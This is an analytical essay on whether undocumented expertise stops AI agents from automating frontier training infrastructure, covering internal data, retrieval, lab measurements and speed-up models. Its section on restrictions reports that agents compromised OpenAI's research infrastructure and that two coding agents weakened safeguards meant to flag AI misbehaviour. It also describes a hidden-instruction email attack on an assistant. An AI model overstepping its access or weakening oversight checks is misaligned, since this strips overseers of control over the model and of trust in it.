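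Recordings like these could show what an engineer looks at before deciding a run is in trouble, even if the engineer couldn't explain the decision. But Meta said it wanted examples of everyday computer use, such as clicking buttons and navigating menus. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found contradictory accounts of whether the recordings ever trained a model. The episode is therefore better evidence that employees may refuse to be recorded than that a model could learn their judgement from recordings.

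## What would internal training miss, and how soon would it go out of date?

Training agents on a lab's own records can remove the barrier only if the records contain the knowledge that matters and are still correct when the model is ready, and if the lab is willing to train on them. Some people who dismiss the barrier argument say this training would remove it quickly. Google's trial suggests that such training works for ordinary software, but Google trained on a trillion tokens, and most labs are much smaller.

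### How much text a lab has

OpenAI's data platform had more than 3,500 internal users in January 2026 (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*). The table below is illustrative and assumes a lab with 2,000 technical staff, 230 working days a year and five years of records. Token counts use OpenAI's rule of thumb, quoted by Fortune (2026), that a token is about four characters and a message of one or two sentences is about 30 tokens.

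| Record | Assumption | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Current code | 100 million lines of 10 tokens | 1 billion |
| Code changes and reviews | 200 per person per year, 2,000 tokens each | 4 billion |
| Documents and incident reports | 50 per person per year, 2,000 tokens each | 1 billion |
| Chat | 40 messages per person per day, 30 tokens each | 2.8 billion |
| **Total written by staff** | | **about 9 billion** |
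| Training logs | 1 terabyte a day for one year | about 91 trillion |

The staff's writing makes up less than 1% of Google's corpus. Doubling both the staff and the number of years would raise it to only about 3%.

Training logs are plentiful, but only a small part of them helps anyone diagnose a failure. According to *L4*, a single large training job can produce several terabytes of logs a day, so four days at the assumed rate would match Google's trillion tokens. If one line in 10,000 is worth keeping (another assumption), a year of logs adds about 9 billion tokens, and the whole corpus is still under 2% of Google's.

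A lab probably doesn't need as much data as Google, though, because Google's corpus covers all its products, and training infrastructure is a small part of any company's software. At Tencent, the gains from fine-tuning had almost stopped by the time the model had seen about 400 million tokens of code. The RefactorForge researchers raised a model's refactoring score by 18 points with 72.5 million tokens. Training on a smaller corpus may also take less compute. Kini and colleagues retrained all of Gemini's parameters partly because LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the model, lacks the capacity to absorb a trillion tokens. A lab with a hundredth of the data might be able to use LoRA.

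Agents are also producing new records very fast. Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion AI tokens in 30 days, according to a report by The Information cited in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Counts like this normally include text that agents reread at every step, and developers described much of the use as waste. Even so, a lack of text is a weak objection to internal training, at least for a lab's code and conventions, and a bigger problem is what the text covers.

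### Failures that leave few examples

Some faults are common enough for a model to learn from, but others occur only once or twice. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, the chips' memory caused 155 interruptions, while cooling and ordinary system memory caused two each, and a fault in a chip's thermal parts caused one. The counts can also overstate how much a model could learn. The 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers, so a model trained on that record would have at most seven independent examples.

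Some faults appear only above a certain job size, so a lab's records of smaller jobs contain no examples of them, however many years the records cover. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes one that occurred at startup, when a job's processes open network connections to one another. Beyond about 64,000 processes, the queue for new connections overflowed and the system dropped some connections without reporting an error.

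Meta found the fault without using a huge number of chips. Its engineers replaced the libraries that control the chips and the network with imitations, so the real communication software could run on ordinary servers. By running 32 processes on each of 3,072 servers, they could imitate the startup of a job with about 98,000 processes. The test also exposed code whose work grew with the square of the number of processes, so doubling the job quadrupled the work. The engineers fixed the dropped connections by making each process retry after increasingly long waits. An agent could learn from tests like this, but only about the software they run, not about hardware faults such as a chip overheating or returning a wrong number.

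Other scalability faults can be seen in the code before it runs. *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2026) presents a tool that looks for operations whose work grows with the size of the system, combined with programming patterns known to cause trouble. An agent could search the same way, but might not do it well. In *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave leading agents 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agents fell substantially short of what real debugging requires, and one recurring problem was "tunnel vision".

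An agent that practises on a smaller replica of a job can learn skills that don't apply to the full-scale job. Xi and colleagues give the example of a team that shrinks the amount of text per step so that a pipeline test fits on a few chips. There may then be too little text to fill the pipeline, and the engineers have to write special code for a situation that never occurs in production. An agent that practised on this replica would learn to handle problems specific to the replica.

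Xi and colleagues' emulator avoids this problem by keeping the full layout. It runs the real program for a few processes at a time, such as eight, until all of them have run, and then combines the timings. This lets a lab study a layout that it has never run at full size. But the emulator leaves out faults missing from the recording, such as a chip that starts to fail halfway through a run.

The remaining option is to cause faults on purpose. Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 failures in dozens of jobs, each running on hundreds of chips, to test a tool that finds the server responsible for a stalled job. The tool named the right server in 97.8% of cases and included it on a short list in the rest. Failures like these make good training data because each comes with a known answer and a lab can make as many as it wants. All of these failures made jobs hang, though, so they would teach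 an agent little about a run that continues with wrong numbers.

Silent data corruption is harder to imitate because real faulty chips differ so much. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared identical training runs on a healthy server and on each of 15 faulty ones that a cloud company had taken out of service. One faulty server got almost 3% of the values wrong in one part of the calculation. Another made about one error per 135 trillion values, and three made none in that test. The errors often came in bursts, and on two servers they were most frequent in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts more load on the system. A simulation that scattered errors evenly would miss both patterns.

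Simulated corruption can still help a lab protect its training runs. *TrainSDC* (2026) used injected faults to develop a protection that kept training close to its fault-free course when faults were sparse. But such experiments are often small. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), for example, injected faults into models of at most 1.3 billion parameters on a single chip.

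None of this puts agents at a special disadvantage with new faults, because the engineers haven't seen them before either. Meta's engineers traced their faults by forming hypotheses and testing them, and an agent can learn that skill from common and simulated faults. For undocumented expertise to be a barrier here, handling many old faults would have to make engineers better at recognising new ones in a way that records of those faults cannot teach.

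### Logs that leave out the reasons

A log records what engineers did, but seldom why. *GPT-4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, quotes OpenAI staff on how they trained that model. Asked how often something looked really bad and then turned out fine, one of them answered "probably about half the time". If engineers look at a dip in a curve, discuss it for an hour and leave the run alone, the log shows a dip and no action, just as it would if nobody had noticed.

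The team also described a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps. It would have been easy to dismiss, but they kept investigating as a matter of discipline. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking training runs, mentions a rare bug in PyTorch's summation function during the same run, which caused silent errors and took a lot of debugging to isolate. A model trained on the code history would learn from the small fix, but not from the important decision to spend time on a problem most teams might have ignored.

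Incident reviews preserve some of these reasons. On the platform that *L4* describes, engineers who solve a failure add the diagnosis and root cause to its report, then archive it for the next person. They had to read logs closely by hand in 89.9% of the 428 failures, so the reports save others from repeating that work. But people write reviews about failures, so a review is unlikely to exist for a run that an engineer correctly left alone. Unless the author takes unusual care, a review will also include only the explanation that turned out to be right.

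Agents can sometimes find the reason in a different record. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that answers OpenAI employees' questions about company data and can search Slack, Google Docs and Notion as well as the data tables. When somebody asked why use of one ChatGPT feature had fallen in December, the agent explained that a logging fault had caused an undercount since 13 November. From the usage data alone, it would have looked as if people had lost interest.

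*ARGUS* (2026), a paper on monitoring training clusters of more than 10,000 chips, describes a trial in which agents diagnosed faults by combining the monitoring system's alerts with the job's layout and past fault patterns. Preliminary experience suggests that the agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes, though engineers still had to confirm the root cause.

Agents' work logs may be the best long-term remedy. An agent that investigates a slow job logs every command and result, and often a written reason for each step, which few engineers would bother to record. These logs are growing quickly. OpenAI reports that median use of its coding agent Codex in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

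The reasons in such logs are the agent's, though, so a model trained on them will learn the agent's misjudgements unless somebody has marked the outcomes. Kini and colleagues left agent-generated records out of their study, and their attempt to reconstruct the reasoning behind old code changes made the model worse at using tools. A lab would have to start collecting good logs now and check them against what happened in each run, so this remedy would help with future runs but do little to capture the expertise behind past ones.

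### Keeping up with changes

Training infrastructure changes while a lab is preparing data about it. Xi and colleagues note that Nvidia has introduced a new chip design about every two years, that companies compete to release new frontier models every three to six months, and that engineers constantly revise the software in between. Some changes are large. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4, because the run needed more computing power than a single cluster could supply.

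Suppose a lab takes two months to collect and clean its records, one month to train on them, and one month for post-training and tests. If it then uses the model for six months, the model's newest knowledge will be between four and ten months old during that time. A method for tracing a slow chip will still work after ten months, but a configuration field may have been renamed. If the lab installed a new type of chip last month, the model's training data won't cover it.

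Updating the model often is possible but expensive with Google's method, because a lab must add its internal data before general pre-training ends. For each update, it must either wait for its next base model or go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the last part of pre-training. Smaller updates are much quicker (CodeCompose's training took four days), but they can cause catastrophic forgetting.

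Out-of-date knowledge can be worse than none, because a model that learned last spring's version of a function may confidently use it after the function has changed. This is the same problem as the familiar function name, except that the lab's own training caused it.

Retrieval solves much of the problem because the agent reads the current version when it needs it. OpenAI's data agent gets a fresh index of table descriptions and code every day, and it queries the live table if its stored information is missing or stale. Its knowledge is at most about a day old, compared with months for the trained model. A sensible lab would train its model on what changes slowly, such as how to investigate a fault, and leave names, versions and settings to retrieval.

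A new chip generation remains difficult for both internal training and retrieval because at first there are no records to train on or retrieve, though the engineers start without them too. Once the engineers discuss the new chip's faults in chat, an agent with access to that chat can read the discussion the next day. Retrieval can therefore pick up new knowledge quickly, but internal training is quick enough only for knowledge that stays current longer than the training cycle.

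### Code that most staff cannot see

The most valuable records may be the ones a lab is least willing to use. Labs reveal little about which employees can open which files, but access clearly varies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI looks for the sources of leaks by finding which documents contain the leaked information and who had access to them. This method would not narrow down the source if every employee could read every document.

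Training on restricted code could undo the restrictions, because models sometimes reproduce their training data. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a model may repeat training text word for word or nearly so when its input closely matches the original context. An agent working in the same files it was trained on would routinely receive such input.

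The training method affects how easily an attack can tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change the model's parameters made the data easier to detect, especially in larger models, while methods that tune only the prompt kept the risk low. A lab's agents would be very large models, and the method that worked for Google changes all the parameters.

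Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that the usual defences cannot guarantee safety. They work at Microsoft, which sells a product based on their proposal. A filter on the model's answers can catch a credit card number, but it can't detect that a paraphrased design decision came from a file this user isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy formally limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, but information about one project is spread over many linked records, and protecting them all together would make the model much less useful.

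Under Microsoft's approach, a person may use a model only if they are allowed to read every document it was trained on. The company must therefore choose a set of people and a set of documents that all of those people are allowed to read. If nobody specifies the people, the approach looks for the two sets that cover the most pairs of person and document.

Suppose 1,000 employees at a lab can read 9,000 files, and 100 of them can also read another 1,000 restricted files. A model for everyone covers 1,000 × 9,000 = 9 million employee-file pairs, and a model for the cleared group covers 100 × 10,000 = 1 million. The automatic choice is the model for everyone, which leaves out the restricted files, where the frontier training code would probably be.

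A lab can avoid this by deciding for itself who is cleared and training a model only for that group. This suits automating training infrastructure fairly well, because the people who would supervise the agents already have access to the code. The lab would have to maintain a separate model, as Google does with GfG, and keep it away from customers and most employees. Kini and colleagues gave Google's strict rules as one reason they did not test openly available models on internal code.

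Besides protecting its secrets, a lab may keep its code out of training so that it can test models on it. One of the OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT-4.5* called the company's internal codebase its best held-out test, meaning text kept out of training to measure how well a model predicts material it has never seen. Training on the codebase would spoil the test for that model. A lab could reserve some of its code for testing, or train only a separate internal version on all of it.

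Retrieval also makes access easier to control. OpenAI's data agent can query only the tables that its user may already query, and the company can withdraw that permission at any time, whereas it can't easily remove a file from a trained model. Retrieval can still leak restricted information, however. Bhatt and colleagues describe an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to an email from her colleague Bob. If Bob hides instructions in his email, the assistant may put information into the reply that only Alice is allowed to see.

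### Which methods reach which expertise

The table compares three ways an agent could acquire the four kinds of undocumented expertise. Reading includes searching files, records and notes during a task. Practice means trying things and learning from the results. "Direct" means that researchers tested the method on that kind of knowledge, usually in ordinary software, and "indirect" means that the evidence comes from something similar. No agent in these tests had to decide whether to stop a frontier-scale run.

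| Kind of expertise | Reading | Internal training | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written down but private | **Direct.** Retrieval more than doubled the share of exact next lines on Tencent's code. | **Direct.** Developers needed fewer iterations with GfG in the trial by Kini and colleagues. | **Direct.** The strongest agents learned unfamiliar programming languages by running code. |
| Evidence in logs and chat | **Direct but preliminary.** Agents shortened diagnosis in *ARGUS*. | **Indirect.** GfG's training data included logs and build fixes, but the trial did not isolate their effect. | **No evidence.** |
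| Unwritten but explainable | **Direct, once somebody writes it down.** Agents then chose the approved login module every time. | **Indirect.** Meta says that engineers' corrections improved its model, but gives no figures. | **Direct for rules that a quick test exposes.** Notes from test runs doubled one model's score on an unfamiliar library. |
| Tacit | **No evidence.** | **Indirect.** Models trained on examples captured shared judgements that written criteria missed, according to Spangher and colleagues. | **No evidence.** Full-scale trials are too expensive to repeat often. |

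## What do the labs' own measurements show?

Only the labs can watch agents work on frontier-scale training infrastructure, and OpenAI has published the most about what it has seen. Its report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers its own researchers and the coding agents they use. In it, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November.

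In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including some of the people who build its infrastructure. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work there, so they were spending a lot of time working in its private systems.

### Fewer questions for the experts

OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure. If undocumented expertise is a barrier to automation, agents would be expected to struggle with this work, since public code is of limited help with a fault in a private system. These reports are anecdotal, but OpenAI describes two other changes consistent with them.

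Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those posts went instead.

The decline doesn't seem to come from researchers doing less. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, though the company also had much more compute by then. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI development into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, every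 category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs.

At office hours, researchers probably ask many questions that a colleague can answer in a sentence, such as why the scheduler keeps rejecting a job. Some of the answers are in private files the researcher hasn't read, and others aren't written down but can be explained. If agents now answer many of these questions, they have acquired some of both kinds of expertise, presumably by reading code and logs and trying things out.

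Other causes may have contributed, since teams tend to fix the problems people ask about most, and some researchers may have started asking colleagues privately. A drop in questions can also exaggerate how much expert work has gone away. Suppose a support team gets 100 questions a week, of which 90 take five minutes each and 10 take three hours each. If agents answer all 90 easy ones, the number of questions falls by 90%, but the workload falls by only 20%, from 37.5 hours to 30. The remaining questions would be the ones that depend most on experience.

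The move away from the support channel could also make it harder for agents to find answers in future. When a question is answered in a shared channel, agents can search the exchange later. When a researcher solves the problem with an agent instead, the solution stays in that session's log, and other agents benefit only if the lab lets them search such logs or somebody writes the answer down.

### How often people step in

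OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them between January and July, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose. However, in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person intervened at least once with a correction or instruction.

An intervention can supply undocumented expertise, as when an engineer tells the agent which budget code to use. But researchers may also step in because they have a better idea for the experiment or because the agent misread a clear request, and both would happen even in a lab that had documented everything. The count is therefore an upper limit on how many of these successes depended on a person supplying undocumented expertise, and the true number could be much lower.

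The count also leaves out how much people contributed. If an engineer spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a task that would have taken a person six hours, the agent has still saved about 97% of the time. Measured by time, the correction is minor, but a defender of the barrier argument can answer that ten minutes from somebody who knows the system may be worth more than the rest of the work, because the task might have failed without that help.

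The method has a more serious limitation for run management. OpenAI measured success only where it could find out how the task had ended, and its charts exclude uncertain cases. Fixing a crashed job has a clear result, but recommending that a fluctuating run be left alone may not. Such a measure is most likely to leave out decisions of the second kind, where tacit knowledge probably matters most.

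### Success without help

The November report concentrates on tasks that agents finished with no intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of the share:

- tasks that would take a person two to four hours: 23% in March, 46% in October
- tasks that would take a person four to eight hours: 13% in March, 35% in October
- monitoring training runs for problems: 79% between 1 August and 18 October
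- writing code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model and delivering its answers to users: 25% in the same period

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise alone doesn't show that the agents improved.

Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of all other tasks. If monitoring grew from none of the delegated work to 39% of it, the overall success rate would still rise from 25% to 46%, almost exactly the rise in the two-to-four-hour group. OpenAI's September report found that monitoring had grown notably since January, so the changing mix of tasks probably explains some of the rise.

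This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Researchers who come to trust their agents also give them harder work, which pushes the success rate down, and OpenAI found in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. Delegation was also changing fast. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September and about four times as much as in mid-August, although part of the increase came from a shift to more expensive models.

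Combining the two reports gives a rough estimate of how often agents succeed with occasional help. If over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished alone would be less than half of all successes, and the total success rate would be above 70%. The true figure could be well below that, because OpenAI changed its method between the reports and agents may need less help now.

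### Watching runs and writing inference code

The gap between 79% and 25% is the most interesting result for the barrier argument because its direction is unexpected. OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring runs, even though that seems to be the task where an agent would most need an engineer's feel for what is normal, and the Apertus engineers had found it the hardest to automate.

A success rate for monitoring is hard to interpret, however, without knowing how many runs had problems. If 80 of every 100 runs were healthy, an agent that always reported "no problem" would score 80%, beating 79% without detecting anything. A lab needs to know how many real problems the agent caught, how early it caught them, and how often it raised a false alarm.

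Most of the monitored runs were probably also small, because OpenAI's researchers run many experiments and only a few jobs at any time can be frontier-scale. An agent could fail on all of those large jobs and barely change the average. The 79% is therefore good evidence that agents can monitor ordinary experiments on a private system, but weak evidence about faults that appear only on tens of thousands of chips.

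OpenAI's 25% success rate on complex inference coding tasks counts only tasks that agents completed without human help. The other 75% probably includes tasks that an agent finished after a correction, although *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes all of them as failures.

Missing know-how could explain the low rate if inference code depends on private knowledge much more than monitoring does, which is possible. An agent watching a run can compare it with the lab's stored logs of earlier runs, while the reason for an odd-looking line of inference code may be known only to the engineer who wrote it. But a lot of good inference software is public, and an agent familiar with it should be able to recognise much of a private system that does the same job.

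Difficulty is a simpler explanation. A monitoring task can end with a message to a researcher, whereas a change to inference code has to give correct results, run fast on particular chips, and not break anything other teams rely on. Agents struggle with such demands even when nothing is private, as the FrontierCode 2.0 scores showed. Task length probably matters less, because OpenAI's agents did only 11 points worse on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones, and the gap here is 54 points.

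Researchers' choices may also widen the gap. Watching an experiment is tedious, so people are likely to hand over nearly all of it, including the easy cases. People who write inference code may make quick fixes themselves and give the agent the problems that have bothered them for a week.

Difficulty probably explains most of the contrast, since it would produce a large gap even in a lab with perfect documentation. Missing know-how could still be lowering both rates. The result is also weak evidence about writing training infrastructure, which is a different category of work from writing inference code, although both involve splitting a model across chips and depend on fast communication.

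### Restrictions on the agents

Security measures, as well as limited ability, may have held agents back during those months. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It restored the service with significant additional restrictions, and teams had to rework their procedures. On 7 August it added security requirements that meant its new Astra model had to run in more tightly protected environments.

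These changes came just before or during the period when OpenAI measured the 79% and the 25%. The agents worked under rules that were only weeks old, and they may have learned an earlier version in training. If so, the monitoring result suggests that agents can cope with recent changes to a private system when they can look things up. The restrictions may have hurt the coding result more, because an agent that can't open a file or run a test on the right hardware will fail however much it knows.

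Trust could also limit automation, separately from expertise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A lab that worries about this will hesitate to give agents control of a large training run, even if the agents have learned everything its engineers know. From outside, this would look much like a lack of expertise, since people would keep doing the work in both cases.

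### Problems that took OpenAI more than a day

Most tasks that researchers hand to agents are routine, but OpenAI also has a test built from unusually hard ones, called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as a set of 20 research and engineering bottlenecks that the company encountered in its own work. Each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some influenced the outcome of large training runs. The test got its name because each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve.

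The model gets a container (an isolated computing environment) with access to the code and the files the run produced. It has to diagnose and explain the problem, which may be an unexpected loss of performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug. It gets one attempt at each solution. Marin's loss spikes are a public example of the kind of problem the test covers.

As of March 2026, the best score was 8.33%, by GPT-5.2-Codex. The test has 20 problems worth 5 percentage points each, so OpenAI must have averaged several rounds to get this score. Five successes in 60 attempts, or three rounds, would produce it. With so few successes, one or two lucky guesses could change which model ranks first.

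OpenAI uses this test and two others to judge whether a model could contribute seriously to AI research. The card describes the results of GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's newest general model, as follows.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench | Data and instructions from 30 public machine-learning competitions, and a chip to train on | Win at least a bronze medal | GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better than the models compared with it |
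| Monorepo-Bench | A copy of a large internal code repository and a description of a change | Make the change and pass hidden tests | GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Code and run files from an internal bottleneck | Explain the cause | The older GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score |

The newer model's advantage was largest on public competitions, small on private code and absent on private bottlenecks. This is the order we would expect if undocumented expertise is a barrier to automation. But the tests also get harder in the same order, and one model's results on three tests are weak evidence of a trend.

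The two private tests differ in how much guidance the agent gets. In Monorepo-Bench, a person has already specified which change to make and sometimes added a hint, so the prompt contains much of the undocumented expertise. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, nobody tells the agent where to look. A model can therefore be useful inside a private repository and still be nearly helpless at finding out what has gone wrong, which is a large part of run management.

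These models succeeded only 8.33% of the time, even though they had the code and the records of the run. This is evidence against the claim that a lab can automate this work just by giving its agents access to its files.

The low score does not show that the models failed for lack of undocumented expertise. OpenAI's engineers had that expertise, and each problem still took a team of them more than a day. An engineer from the same company who had not heard about the problem, and who had to name the cause in a single answer, might also fail most of the time. OpenAI chose the problems because they were hard for people with all the relevant expertise, so one would expect a low score even if expertise made no difference.

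Unlike an agent in the container, the engineers could also run new experiments on the cluster, ask whoever wrote the code, and be wrong several times before they were right. ByteDance's engineers needed a new experiment to trace their gradual slowdown. If the saved files don't include the result of the experiment needed to identify the cause, an agent has to guess, however much it knows.

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, longer runs or other tools could improve them. The score is also old. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled the rate at which they completed two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and the company moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

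In March, OpenAI ruled out, based on the three results, that GPT-5.4 Thinking had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as the ability of a "performant mid-career research engineer". The research intern that OpenAI announced in September is a lower standard, since an intern works on well-defined tasks under direction. In training infrastructure, the difference between the two is largely undocumented expertise, which an intern would get by asking a mid-career engineer.

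### What staff think of the agents

Researchers who work with agents every day may know things about them that success rates don't measure. For its November report, OpenAI asked staff how much they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the survey covered 101 people, and the headcount question concerned three months of access.

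For a team of ten, 40% means four colleagues, but the answer doesn't mean that agents could replace any four. The six who stay would still know how the systems work and could correct the agents. A team that gave up the only person who understood its checkpoint software might regret the trade, especially after the three months were over. People may also say they would give up more colleagues than they really would, because the choice is hypothetical.

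The interviews were more mixed. Staff criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. Some of labs' most closely guarded know-how is about pre-training, so agents' contribution there is evidence against the view that private knowledge shuts them out. But having an insight about how to train a model is different from being able to keep the training job running.

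### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish the share of their AI research and development that AI does, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic found that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with each task weighted by the time a person would need for it.

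"Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. A task can count even if a person corrected Claude along the way, so Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things and don't show which lab's agents are better. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the index, and a model may be a poor judge of how much of a job another copy of itself did.

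The 26% figure covers all AI development, so the share for training infrastructure could be far higher or lower. In one of Anthropic's examples, which is close to training infrastructure work, Claude diagnoses a broken pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer needs little undocumented expertise to approve a repair that has passed a good test. But if the test can't reproduce the conditions of the real job, the engineer has to judge whether the fix will hold, which is much the same judgement engineers made before the agent did the repairs.

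Outsiders have had some chance to check claims like these. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

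METR reported that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about what it meant. The redactions are also relevant to premise 2 of the barrier argument, that public data lacks the expertise needed at the frontier. Anthropic evidently believes that some of what it knows about using AI to build AI would help its competitors, and for now neither those competitors nor agents trained on public text can read it.

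## How much would a remaining barrier slow AI-built successors?

If labs never manage to pass all their training expertise on to their agents and people keep doing part of the work, agents could still help build the next generation of models, but the human part would limit the speedup. How much this limit matters depends mostly on how fast the agents are and how much of a project's time is spent waiting for computation.

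### The speed-up formula

Amdahl's law, a 1967 formula for computers that split a job among many processors, describes how the work that doesn't get faster limits the overall speed-up. If p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If agents take over 80% of a project that would take people 100 days, and work five times faster than people, the people's part still takes 20 days and the agents' part takes 16. The project then takes 36 days, which is 2.8 times faster. If agents can do 95% of the work, it takes 5 + 19 = 24 days, which is 4.2 times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law this way, with agents in place of processors and human thinking about new problems as the fixed part. Even with infinitely fast agents, the first project would take at least 20 days and the second at least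 5.

The work done by people takes up a larger share of the project as the rest gets faster. In the first example, it grows from 20% of the time to 56% (20 of 36 days). OpenAI expects the same in its own research, with the least automatable tasks taking a larger share of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

A small amount of undocumented expertise may therefore matter little now but much more once agents are faster. With agents that work five times faster, automating the last 5% of the work would raise the overall speed-up from 4.2 times to 5 times. With agents that work 50 times faster, it would raise it from 14.5 times to 50 times.

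### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that agents and people take turns, but they can often work at the same time. An engineer can check a job's layout the day before the launch, or write a test in the afternoon for agents to use overnight. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product team whose agents regularly worked on a single task for more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. If the people's 20 days of work in the first example ran alongside the agents' 16 days, the project would take 20 days and the speed-up would be 5 instead of 2.8.

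The part of the work that people do can also grow, because someone has to check what the agents produce. Lopopolo's team used to spend every Friday cleaning up bad AI-written code. If checking added 10 days of human work to the 100-day project, the project would take 46 days, and the speed-up would fall to 2.2.

A lab may also do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* calls this the counterpoint to Amdahl's law and credits it to Gustafson (1988). If people keep spending 20% of the time on their part, and agents work five times faster than people during the other 80%, the lab gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 times as much done. But all of the extra work is routine work that agents can already do. The lab could run many more small experiments, but it would not get more of the judgement that a frontier-scale run needs.

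Extra routine work can partly make up for scarce judgement, however. A lab with few people who can predict how a layout will perform could have agents test dozens of layouts instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, represents this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when more of one task compensates more easily for less of another. The model also separates the share of tasks that AI can do, α, from AI's output per chip on those tasks. With unlimited AI output on the automated tasks, the speed-up is at most [1 / (1 − α)]^(1 / (1 − σ)). For α = 80%, that limit is 5 when σ is close to 0, as in Amdahl's law, but 25 when σ is 0.5. Nobody has measured σ for training infrastructure, so the limit is very uncertain.

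Computing time is probably the biggest omission. Suppose a 10-week project has six weeks of work that agents could speed up and four weeks of waiting for experiments to run. The table compares the speed-up with and without the waiting.

| Share of the work agents do | Agents 5 times faster | Agents 50 times faster | 5 times faster, with waiting | 50 times faster, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
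| 80% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 5 | 50 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

When waiting time is included, removing the barrier completely makes little difference to the speed-up. Even with the faster agents, going from 95% to 100% raises it only from 2.3 to 2.4.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, all found through the interviewers' professional networks. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times faster, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would go between 2 and 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint.

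In a more recent pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years' worth of AI progress (2018 to 2024) could happen in two, even assuming that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

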